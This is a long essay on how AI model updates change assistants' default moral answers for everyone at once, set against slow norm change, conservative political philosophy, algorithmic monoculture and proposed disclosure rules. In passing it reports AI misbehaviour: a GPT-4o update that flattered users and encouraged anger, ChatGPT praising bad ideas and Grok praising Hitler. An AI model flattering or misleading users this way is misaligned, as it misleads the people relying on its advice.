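| Share who have adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2.3 years |
| 50% | about 6.6 years |
| 90% | about 11.8 years |

These values suit consumer goods, and a moral norm could take much longer to spread. The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts and nobody changes back, which poorly describes a contested moral question.

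### How often adults change their minds

A moral view can become more common because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how much lasting change occurs within individuals. They used answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

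Researchers compared two models of how a person's answers change across interviews. In the active updating model, new experience moves each answer y(t) away from the previous one by v(t), so y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t). In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency U and each answer departs from it only temporarily, so y(t) = U + v(t). The models make different predictions about someone whose answer changes between the first and second interviews. Under active updating, that person should give the new answer again in the third interview, while under settled dispositions they are as likely to return to the old one.

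One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If none of them had lastingly changed their view, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

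That was typical of the 183 questions Kiley and Vaisey studied. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of them, and no more than 5 percent of people appeared to change for good on any question. Some views were still forming in early adulthood. All the evidence of updating on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die came from people aged 30 or under. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* and found that settled dispositions fitted best in 71 percent of 536 cases and active updating in 16 percent.

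Other researchers objected that a few years is too short a period. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running surveys from five countries and found that people do change persistently as they move through life, although by little compared with the lasting differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the dispute to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 survey questions, it found that change within individuals was common but generally small. The two sides are now fairly close on how much people change.

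These findings fit Hackenburg and colleagues' observation that the effect of a persuasive conversation faded over the following months. They also suggest that an update's influence would depend on users' ages. ChatGPT's users are unusually young, and young adults are the most likely to keep a new opinion on a question like the treatment of the dying.

Kiley and Vaisey's first method couldn't detect a shift that moved everyone's answers in the same direction, which is the shift an AI update would cause if it affected opinion. Their second method could, and most questions fitted a statistical model in which the average answer did not change over four years. But the surveys ended in 2014, so they show how stable opinion was before people had chatbots to consult.

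### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Gay rights were the most striking exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data, with lasting change within individuals on all six questions. The political scientist Burge (2018) thinks same-sex marriage is probably the fastest-moving issue that social science has ever measured. Survey figures come from his article, Rosenfeld in *Moving a Mountain*, Newsday, and Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026). Each survey worded its question differently, so only figures from the same survey are strictly comparable.

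| Year | Adults who supported legal same-sex marriage | Where same-sex couples could marry |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11.6% (General Social Survey) | No state |
| 1996 | 27% (Gallup) | No state |
| 2004 | | Massachusetts, from May |
| 2007 | 37% (Pew) | Still only Massachusetts |
| 2008 | | Connecticut; California for under five months |
| 2009–2010 | | Iowa, Vermont, New Hampshire, Washington DC |
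| 2011–2012 | | New York; voters approved it in Maine, Maryland and Washington state |
| 2013 | | California again, Delaware, Hawaii, Minnesota, New Jersey, New Mexico, Rhode Island |
| 2014 | | About 19 more states, mostly through federal courts |
| 2015 | | Every state, from 26 June |
| 2016 | 59.2% (General Social Survey) | Every state |
| 2022–2023 | 71% (Gallup) | Every state |
| 2026 | 65% (Gallup) | Every state |

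Generational replacement can't explain a rise this fast. Roughly half of the adults of 2016 had been children, or not yet born, in 1988. Suppose every one of them supported same-sex marriage and nobody in the older half had changed since 1988. Support would have reached only

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 11.6 = 55.8 percent,

which is below the 59.2 percent that the survey found. Younger adults were nowhere near unanimous, so a great many older people must have changed their minds.

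Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a national sample from 2008 to 2016 in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*. They argue that opinion changed too quickly for cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, to be the only cause. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which covers 13,483 adults, attributes the rise mainly to the time period, meaning that people of all ages became more supportive together. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, treat 1973 to 1991 as a separate period, before support began to rise rapidly. According to Downey, in *Sexual morality*, opposition to same-sex relations barely changed between 1972 and 1990, then fell by almost 50 points in 30 years.

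A general loosening of moral attitudes doesn't explain it either. Downey finds that disapproval of extramarital sex has hardly changed in 50 years, and Burge reports that support for abortion on demand rose only from about 38 to 46 percent in 35 years. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the exception to intense public attention, campaigning and changes of position among political leaders. Public attention is limited, so opinion can change this much on only a few issues at once. Views on legalising marijuana also changed greatly, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

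Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report that support then fell from 71 to 65 percent by May 2026, with a continuing decline among Republicans. The Bass curve cannot describe this partial reversal because no version of it can turn downwards.

### Eleven years and a few days

Eleven years passed between the first state law and the last. In the Bass example, adoption takes about 9.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, while OpenAI has finished rolling out some updates in under a week. A rollout also has no q, Bass's term for imitation, because its pace depends only on the developer's schedule and not on how many people already have the new version.

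Same-sex marriage spread slowly, and at every stage some places had not adopted it. In 2008 a voter in New York could look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying for four years, and check whether the predicted harms or benefits had appeared. Residents of each state also debated the question themselves, in legislatures, courts, churches and referendum campaigns. They often opposed it, and in November 2004 alone, voters in 11 states added bans to their constitutions.

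States adapted the idea too. Vermont created civil unions in 2000, giving couples most of the legal rights of marriage without the name, and moved to marriage nine years later. New York's 2011 law exempted religious organisations. Voters in some states reversed legalisation for a time. California's voters stopped new same-sex marriages in November 2008, and the weddings did not resume until 2013. Maine's voters repealed their state's law in 2009 before it took effect, then approved same-sex marriage three years later.

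When a moral norm spreads slowly, people can compare those who have adopted it with those who haven't. A model update leaves little time for this as it rolls out. In a staged release, users who haven't received the update form a comparison group for a few days or weeks, and users of rival assistants form a looser one. Even if slower spread gives people more chances to notice mistakes, it may not make those mistakes easier to correct.

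Another difference is that the Bass curve tracks people who have adopted a norm, while a rollout curve tracks people who will receive a new answer if they ask. On the earlier assumptions about how often people ask about euthanasia, about 5 percent of ChatGPT users will have received the new answer after a year, even though the rollout finished in the first week. In the Bass example, about 3.6 percent of the population has adopted the norm by then. Many of the 5 percent, however, will have read the answer and kept their old opinion.

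Opinion could therefore still follow a slow S-shaped path after an instant change in the answers, with the assistant as one more influence on it. If the new answers encouraged the norm, they might raise p a little for everyone. An increase from 0.03 to 0.04 would bring the halfway point forward from about 6.6 years to 5.8. If the assistant discouraged the norm and lowered p to 0.02, the halfway point would move back to about 7.6 years. Nobody has estimated how much an update changes p.

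### When people's norms changed all at once

Human institutions can also change a rule for everyone on the same day. On 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, required every state to let same-sex couples marry. Three quarters of the rise in national support for same-sex marriage came before the ruling. Gallup found 27 percent support in 1996, 60 percent in May 2015 and 71 percent at the later peak.

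But the states had not moved equally, and there is some evidence that the way the change arrived mattered. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analysed about a million online responses, collected over 12 years, that measured bias against gay people. Bias was already falling, and it fell faster after a state legalised same-sex marriage. In states that changed only because of the federal ruling, bias rose afterwards. This doesn't prove that imposing the change caused the backlash, because the participants had chosen to visit the website and these states differed from the others in many ways.

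The law on interracial marriage changed well before part of the public did. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967. Five years later, Kiley and Vaisey note, over 40 percent of American adults still supported a law against such marriages. It took three decades for that view to become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Opinion on abortion, by contrast, barely moved in the decades after the Court legalized it nationwide in 1973, as Burge's figures show, and in 2022 the Court returned the question to the states.

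National laws can also change without changing public opinion. Britain's Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965, and for decades afterwards polls found that most people wanted it back. These laws and rulings changed what people could do, which an assistant's answer cannot, yet many people still opposed them for a long time.

In August 2018 Pope Francis changed the Catholic Church's catechism to call the death penalty "inadmissible". Like a revised model specification, the new wording changed the teaching without compelling anyone to obey. It applied at once to more than a billion Catholics, but it reached most of them through bishops, priests and teachers, who could explain it, play it down or leave it out. Many American Catholics continued to support the death penalty. A developer's new wording can reach an AI assistant's users without anyone in between to soften it.

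School curricula change what a whole country teaches in a single year, but they reach only people in school. On Kiley and Vaisey's evidence, most views on gender, race and family are settled by the age of 18, so a new lesson reaches pupils while they are still forming these views. People who had the new lesson then take about 30 years to become most of the adult population. An AI model update reaches pupils and pensioners in the same week, though it may affect the pupils more.

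Broadcasting is the closest parallel to a model update, because millions of people hear the same words on the same evening. It can change moral views. Jensen and Oster (2009) compared Indian villages that got cable television at different times and found that women were less likely to call domestic violence acceptable after it arrived. But viewers know that their neighbours saw the same programme and can argue about it the next day, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about a dying parent has no way of knowing that thousands of other people received a similar answer, or that last month's would have been different.

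## Whether a change made everywhere at once is harder to correct

Suppose a new version of ChatGPT gave worse advice than the old one about caring for a dying parent, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Families who followed the advice would have few people to compare themselves with, because almost everyone who asked that month would have received much the same answer. Conservative thinkers worried about sudden, uniform change long before AI assistants existed, and their reasons also apply to model updates.

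### The traditionalist argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers understand conservatism as scepticism about abstract reasoning in politics, together with an appeal to living tradition that still allows limited reform. Applied to model updates, that outlook gives an argument in five steps:

1. Moral practices that have lasted contain knowledge that no single person or company can state in full.
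2. Nobody can foresee all the effects of changing such a practice, and some effects take years to appear.
3. People therefore discover mistakes mainly by trying a change and comparing those who made it with those who didn't.
4. When a change spreads unevenly, the people it hasn't reached provide that comparison, and they escape the harm if the change was a mistake.
5. An update that reaches everyone at once leaves no such people, so a mistake does more damage before anyone notices it.

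The first two steps owe most to Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament who attacked the French revolutionaries for redesigning a state from abstract principles. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke suspected that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He compared reforming a state to an experimental science, because a measure that does harm at first may turn out well, and an attractive plan may end badly. He therefore wanted reformers to go slowly, so that "the effect of each step is watched" and the first step guides the second. He agreed that this might take many years and said that it should.

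Burke defended institutions that had served a country for centuries, but no assistant's default answer on euthanasia is more than a few years old. His argument therefore gives little reason to prefer GPT-5's answers to its successor's, and a better reason to be wary of any version that displaces what people have learned from one another about how to treat the dying.

The philosopher Michael Oakeshott made the point about unforeseen effects more precisely in "On Being Conservative", a lecture he gave in Swansea in 1956, according to Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* (2024). He wrote that "The total change is always more extensive than the change designed", in a passage reproduced in Pollack's *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd* (2009). He concluded that the innovator bears the burden of proof, that a small change to fix a specific defect is better than a large one aimed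 at general improvement, and that reformers should go slowly and pause to observe the results.

Some updates fit Oakeshott's description well. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, which produced a model that encouraged people's anger. xAI told Grok to distrust the media, and its answers on abortion and discrimination moved to the left. Both edits were modest, and a developer can't judge the size of an update's effect from the size of the edit, so Oakeshott's preference for small changes offers less protection here than he might have hoped.

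Oakeshott might not have applied his argument to assistants. Liberty Fund quotes him as saying that a person can consistently be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else. Nobody has to obey ChatGPT, and it resembles a government only in that one decision made in one office changes what very many people receive.

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained why the comparison between groups matters. He thought that people rely on moral rules whose purpose they often can't explain. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3605* (2021), he argued that new rules took hold because the groups that followed them "prospered more than others". This can happen only if groups follow somewhat different rules at the same time. Hayek contrasted voluntary rules, which a person can break if willing to face other people's disapproval, with rules that an authority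 imposes, which can change only abruptly and for everyone together. If everyone has to serve the same ideals, he warned, people can learn that the ideals were harmful only from the decline of the whole nation.

Readers can ignore a model's default moral answer, as they can a voluntary rule, but it changes abruptly for everyone, as an imposed rule does. Hayek's warning therefore applies only as far as people follow these answers, and the evidence that they do so for long is weak.

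Hayek's theory also has gaps. Zywicki, a legal scholar, points out that Hayek never fully explained what was competing with what, or how the better rules won. Prosperity is a poor test of morality, since slave-owning societies have prospered. Hayek himself accepted that the moral beliefs a society grows up with are not always beneficial.

The best-known argument for local experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent, written when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's 1925 licence requirement for entering the ice-making business. Brandeis called the economic and social sciences "largely uncharted seas" and argued that a state may "serve as a laboratory", trying new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". He also warned that preventing experiments is a grave responsibility. His dissent therefore supports letting some places change while others wait, but not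 freezing a default.

Comparing places can show what a change leads to, but not whether it is right. If one state allows assisted dying and its neighbour doesn't, voters can check whether the safeguards work and whether doctors put pressure on disabled patients. The comparison won't settle the question for someone who believes that ending a patient's life is wrong whatever the consequences. Adopting a change in some places before others is therefore best at exposing factual mistakes that people's moral views depend on.

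### Why keeping the old version is not neutral

The usual alternative to updating an assistant is keeping the existing version, which also gives everyone the same default. Traditionalists instead compare a uniform update with a change that spreads unevenly. The same company chose the existing default earlier, perhaps with less information, so never revising the model would not leave moral questions to the accumulated judgment of many nations.

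This reply holds even if an update is unannounced or people's views have already changed, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or undoing the change. But it doesn't answer the objection to uniformity. Someone persuaded by Hayek should want several versions in use at once rather than one old version for everybody.

A revision may also correct a wrong. A reader of Pollack's blog objected that conservatives had resisted the end of slavery, votes for women and civil rights. Pollack answered that he didn't defend dogmatic resistance to a change that careful thought shows to be just. But people often disagree at the time about what careful thought shows, so his answer gives a developer little guidance.

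Delaying an update can also harm people. When OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, a release spread over several years would have left many of them with worse replies. If an update really corrects a wrong, it is good for people's views to move with it. The danger is that the developer may be mistaken about what is wrong, and a silent update makes this worse because nobody outside the company gets the chance to disagree.

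### One adviser for a thousand people

A shared adviser can cause a different problem, which doesn't depend on the value of tradition. Imagine that 1,000 people each ask whether some act is wrong and believe the answer. Each has a different adviser, each adviser has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, 100 people get a wrong answer. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays from the average, is

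√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5,

so the number of people with a wrong answer will almost always be between 70 and 130.

Now suppose all 1,000 people share one adviser, who also has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Either all of them get a wrong answer or none do. The average number of wrong answers is still 100, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300.

Each person runs the same risk in both cases, but the group doesn't. If the 1,000 people voted on the question, separate advisers would almost never lead the majority to the wrong answer, since that would take more than 500 mistakes. The shared adviser would mislead the majority one time in ten. The case of separate advisers is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. According to the theorem, a majority of independent voters, each more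 likely than not to be right, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, and many people would deny that the question of euthanasia has one.

Human advisers don't make unrelated mistakes either. Hedden and Raghavan note that people's errors go together because they share a culture, biases and information. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates. If ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' mistakes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the standard deviation for n people is

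√(n × 0.1 × 0.9 × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

| Correlation between advisers' mistakes | Average number of people with a wrong answer, out of 1,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate, unrelated advisers) | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 212 |
| 1 (one shared adviser) | 100 | 300 |

Even a weak correlation between advisers matters a great deal in a large group. If the priests, doctors and relatives whom people used to consult had a correlation of only 0.1, replacing them with one assistant would roughly triple the spread, compared with a thirtyfold increase if they were unrelated. Nobody has measured the actual correlation.

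The calculation for a shared adviser, with its standard deviation of 300, also applies only to faults in the default itself, which every copy shares. If an assistant instead gives a bad reply to one user in ten purely by chance, its users are in the same position as people with separate advisers, and the standard deviation is 9.5. Anthropic's constitution raises the concern about shared faults in Claude. Copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

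Having rival assistants reduces the problem if they make different mistakes. If the 1,000 people were divided equally among ten assistants whose mistakes were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall to about 95. In practice, the assistants have similar general outlooks, so the reduction would be smaller.

If the harm from wrong answers simply adds up, one shared adviser and many separate ones are equally bad on average. The shared adviser is worse if wrong answers reinforce one another, as when a colleague repeats what ChatGPT told her and seems to confirm what it told you. It is also worse if nobody is left who believes the right answer and can argue for it. But a shared mistake is easier to trace. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the interplay of many. A developer can also fix one model for everyone, whereas 100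 mistaken priests and doctors would each need persuading.

### What research on shared hiring algorithms adds

Most research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one system, is about hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show mathematically that when all employers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer acting alone. This can happen without any sudden failure. After one employer hires the top candidate, the next employer to use the same ranking repeats its errors, whereas its own judgment would add new information.

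Later work has made this less alarming. Hedden and Raghavan describe the loss as modest and say it occurs only under particular conditions. They also argue that employers who benefit from independent information will find it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe don't apply directly to moral answers, because people who ask about euthanasia aren't competing for a limited supply of them. An employer that hires badly has a commercial reason to look for a better method, but that reassurance may not apply here either, because someone who receives a slanted moral answer may never see a sign that anything is wrong.

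Bommasani and colleagues raise a different concern in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), that shared systems will reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without one however employers choose. That answer doesn't apply to moral advice, because there is no fixed number of people who can receive a sympathetic answer. If an assistant regularly treated a minority religion's view of marriage least sympathetically, a believer would probably get that treatment in every conversation, whereas human advisers would vary more.

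Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it leads to too little exploration. They simulated 1,000 people who arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone chooses the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture, each person sees the results of everyone before them. Without monoculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a few early trials that everyone can see. At the end, Hedden and Raghavan pooled all the results and checked whether the better option had the better record.

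In the simulation, separate groups identified the better option more reliably than a single population did, and increasing the number of groups improved reliability further. If the better option does badly at first by chance, a single population may abandon it and never discover the mistake, but separate groups are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. The simulation is close to a formal version of Hayek's and Brandeis's arguments. It fits moral questions less well, because the simulated people can see clearly whether each choice succeeded. Someone who cuts off his brother on ChatGPT's advice may not know for years whether it was a good decision, and he is unlikely to report the result to OpenAI.

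Hedden and Raghavan add that designers can make a shared system explore, although few users would accept a worse option today so that others can learn from it. A shared system can also combine many sources. In their hiring simulations, a single algorithm that averaged the separate employers' estimates performed best, slightly ahead of the separate employers and further ahead of an ordinary shared algorithm.

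An assistant that describes several views of euthanasia without choosing one may slow people's convergence on a single opinion, because readers with different values can take different things from the same answer. This works even if an update is unannounced, provided that the new version still describes the views fairly. It fails if the update changed which views the assistant includes or how much space each gets, since every reader then gets the same slanted selection and may think it is balanced.

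### Undoing an update

A developer can withdraw an update far faster than a society can give up a norm, because nobody has the power to withdraw a norm. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update within five days, and xAI sometimes reversed its edits to Grok within a week. This difference is a good reason to tolerate more risk from an update than from a law or a change in custom.

A rollback restores the earlier answers, but it doesn't restore the views of people who have already read the changed ones. If an update changes 240,000 replies a week, as assumed earlier, it would change about 170,000 in five days. The effect on opinion would probably fade over the following months, as it did in the experiments. People also act on advice, though, and someone who broke off an engagement or refused a treatment that week can't reverse the decision by reading a better answer later.

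The argument that a change made everywhere at once is easy to reverse fails almost completely if the update was silent and its effect was small. Companies reversed updates in 2025 because users saw Grok praising Hitler or ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI took 25 days to restore GPT-5.2's reasoning time, although it had all the records. A small shift in answers about assisted dying might last until the company replaced the model.

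Another reply is that a central edit leaves a record, whereas a change in custom usually has no date or author. Historians still argue about why American opinion on same-sex marriage changed so fast, while xAI could say that someone had edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 one morning. People can also use the record to find out later what went wrong, even if their views have changed. But the developer usually keeps it private, and if the update was unannounced, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about.

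Old versions and rival assistants can also provide comparisons. Even after a silent update, a researcher with access to a pinned old version can ask it and the new version the same question. That shows how the answers differ, but the traditionalist wants to know how the people who received them fared. For that, researchers need people who kept using the old version or a different assistant. Such people exist, but they chose their assistant and may have differed from other users beforehand. If ChatGPT's users had already changed their minds and influenced their friends, even people who never used ChatGPT would no longer show what would have happened without the update.

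### Remedies

A staged rollout with a held-back group comes closest to restoring what staggered adoption provides. The developer gives the new version to most users but keeps a randomly chosen few on the old one for several months. It can then survey people in both groups who asked about a subject, which is far more sensitive than surveying the public. Suppose their views on euthanasia differ by 1.9 points out of 100, the effect that persuasive conversations still had after ten months, and that answers have a standard deviation of 30. Detecting the difference would take about

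2 × (2.8 × 30 ÷ 1.9)² ≈ 3,900

people in each group. If OpenAI held back 1 percent of ChatGPT's users, or 12 million people, and 1 in 1,000 of them asked about euthanasia each week, 12,000 people in that group would have asked within a week. An effect half as large, which is more realistic for ordinary answers, would require four times as many people in each group, or about 15,600.

Companies already try new versions on a small share of users, so they have most of the tools to run a trial that withholds an update from some people. But the trial would have to measure people's moral judgments and not just how much they liked the answers. It would also require OpenAI to identify who had asked about euthanasia and question them about it, which some users would find more intrusive than the update. And if the new version were safer, the users kept on the old one would face more risk.

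Publishing answers from before and after an update would cost less and be less intrusive. A developer could ask the old and new versions 100 contested questions, repeating each question 1,300 times per version, which is enough to detect shifts of roughly 5 points. The resulting 260,000 replies would be a small fraction of the billions that ChatGPT writes each week. The New York Times's test of Grok showed that such comparisons can reveal changes that a company's description doesn't mention.

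If the list of questions were fixed, though, a developer could train a model to keep those answers steady while others changed. An independent body could guard against this by keeping some questions secret. The published answers should also be full replies, because yes-or-no answers would hide a change in emphasis.

The easiest remedy is to announce changes, which OpenAI now promises to do even for subtle updates. But if a notice describes only style, people won't know how the model's moral answers changed. Developers also can't announce effects they haven't noticed, as when OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time. Notices work best when developers also publish the model's answers, so that both they and the public can see what changed.

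Letting users choose a version would preserve some of the variety that Hayek valued. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but only for paying users, who are a minority. People may also prefer a worse adviser, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did with the flattering model, so users might choose versions by how much they like to hear that they are right. Keeping old models running also costs money, so a company will eventually withdraw them.

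Outside tests before release could catch some problems that the developer misses. Burke wrote that every plan he had seen could be improved by people with much less understanding than its author. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports him, since a few employees sensed a problem that its automated tests had missed. But the company was free to overrule those employees. Outside testers would need the power to publish their concerns, and access to ChatGPT's chat page, not just its programming interface.

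Testing takes time, and some repairs are urgent. When Grok began praising Hitler, few people would have wanted xAI to wait two weeks for an outside review before turning the bot off. A sensible rule would let developers restore an earlier version immediately but require tests before they release a new one. The rule would be harder to apply to system prompts because they can change so often. xAI changed Grok's several times in one week in July 2025.

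Some laws already require developers to disclose major changes, but for other purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. The report covers topics such as the model's intended uses and, for large companies, its catastrophic risks. Developers don't have to report whether the model's answers to moral questions have changed, and an edit to a system prompt would probably not count as a substantial modification.

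The EU's AI Act also has rules on "substantial modification", but they apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An assistant answering a question about abortion would not normally count as high-risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more relevant because it covers model specifications and system prompts, but companies report these to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full.

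A law on models' default moral answers could require developers to publish the old and new versions' answers to a set of questions whenever the answers changed by more than a stated amount. This requirement would apply to both prompt edits and retraining, and would catch unannounced updates if regulators could run their own checks. The law should require only disclosure. If a government could also reject a new answer on abortion, it could choose the default for everyone, and its mistakes would be as uniform as a developer's.
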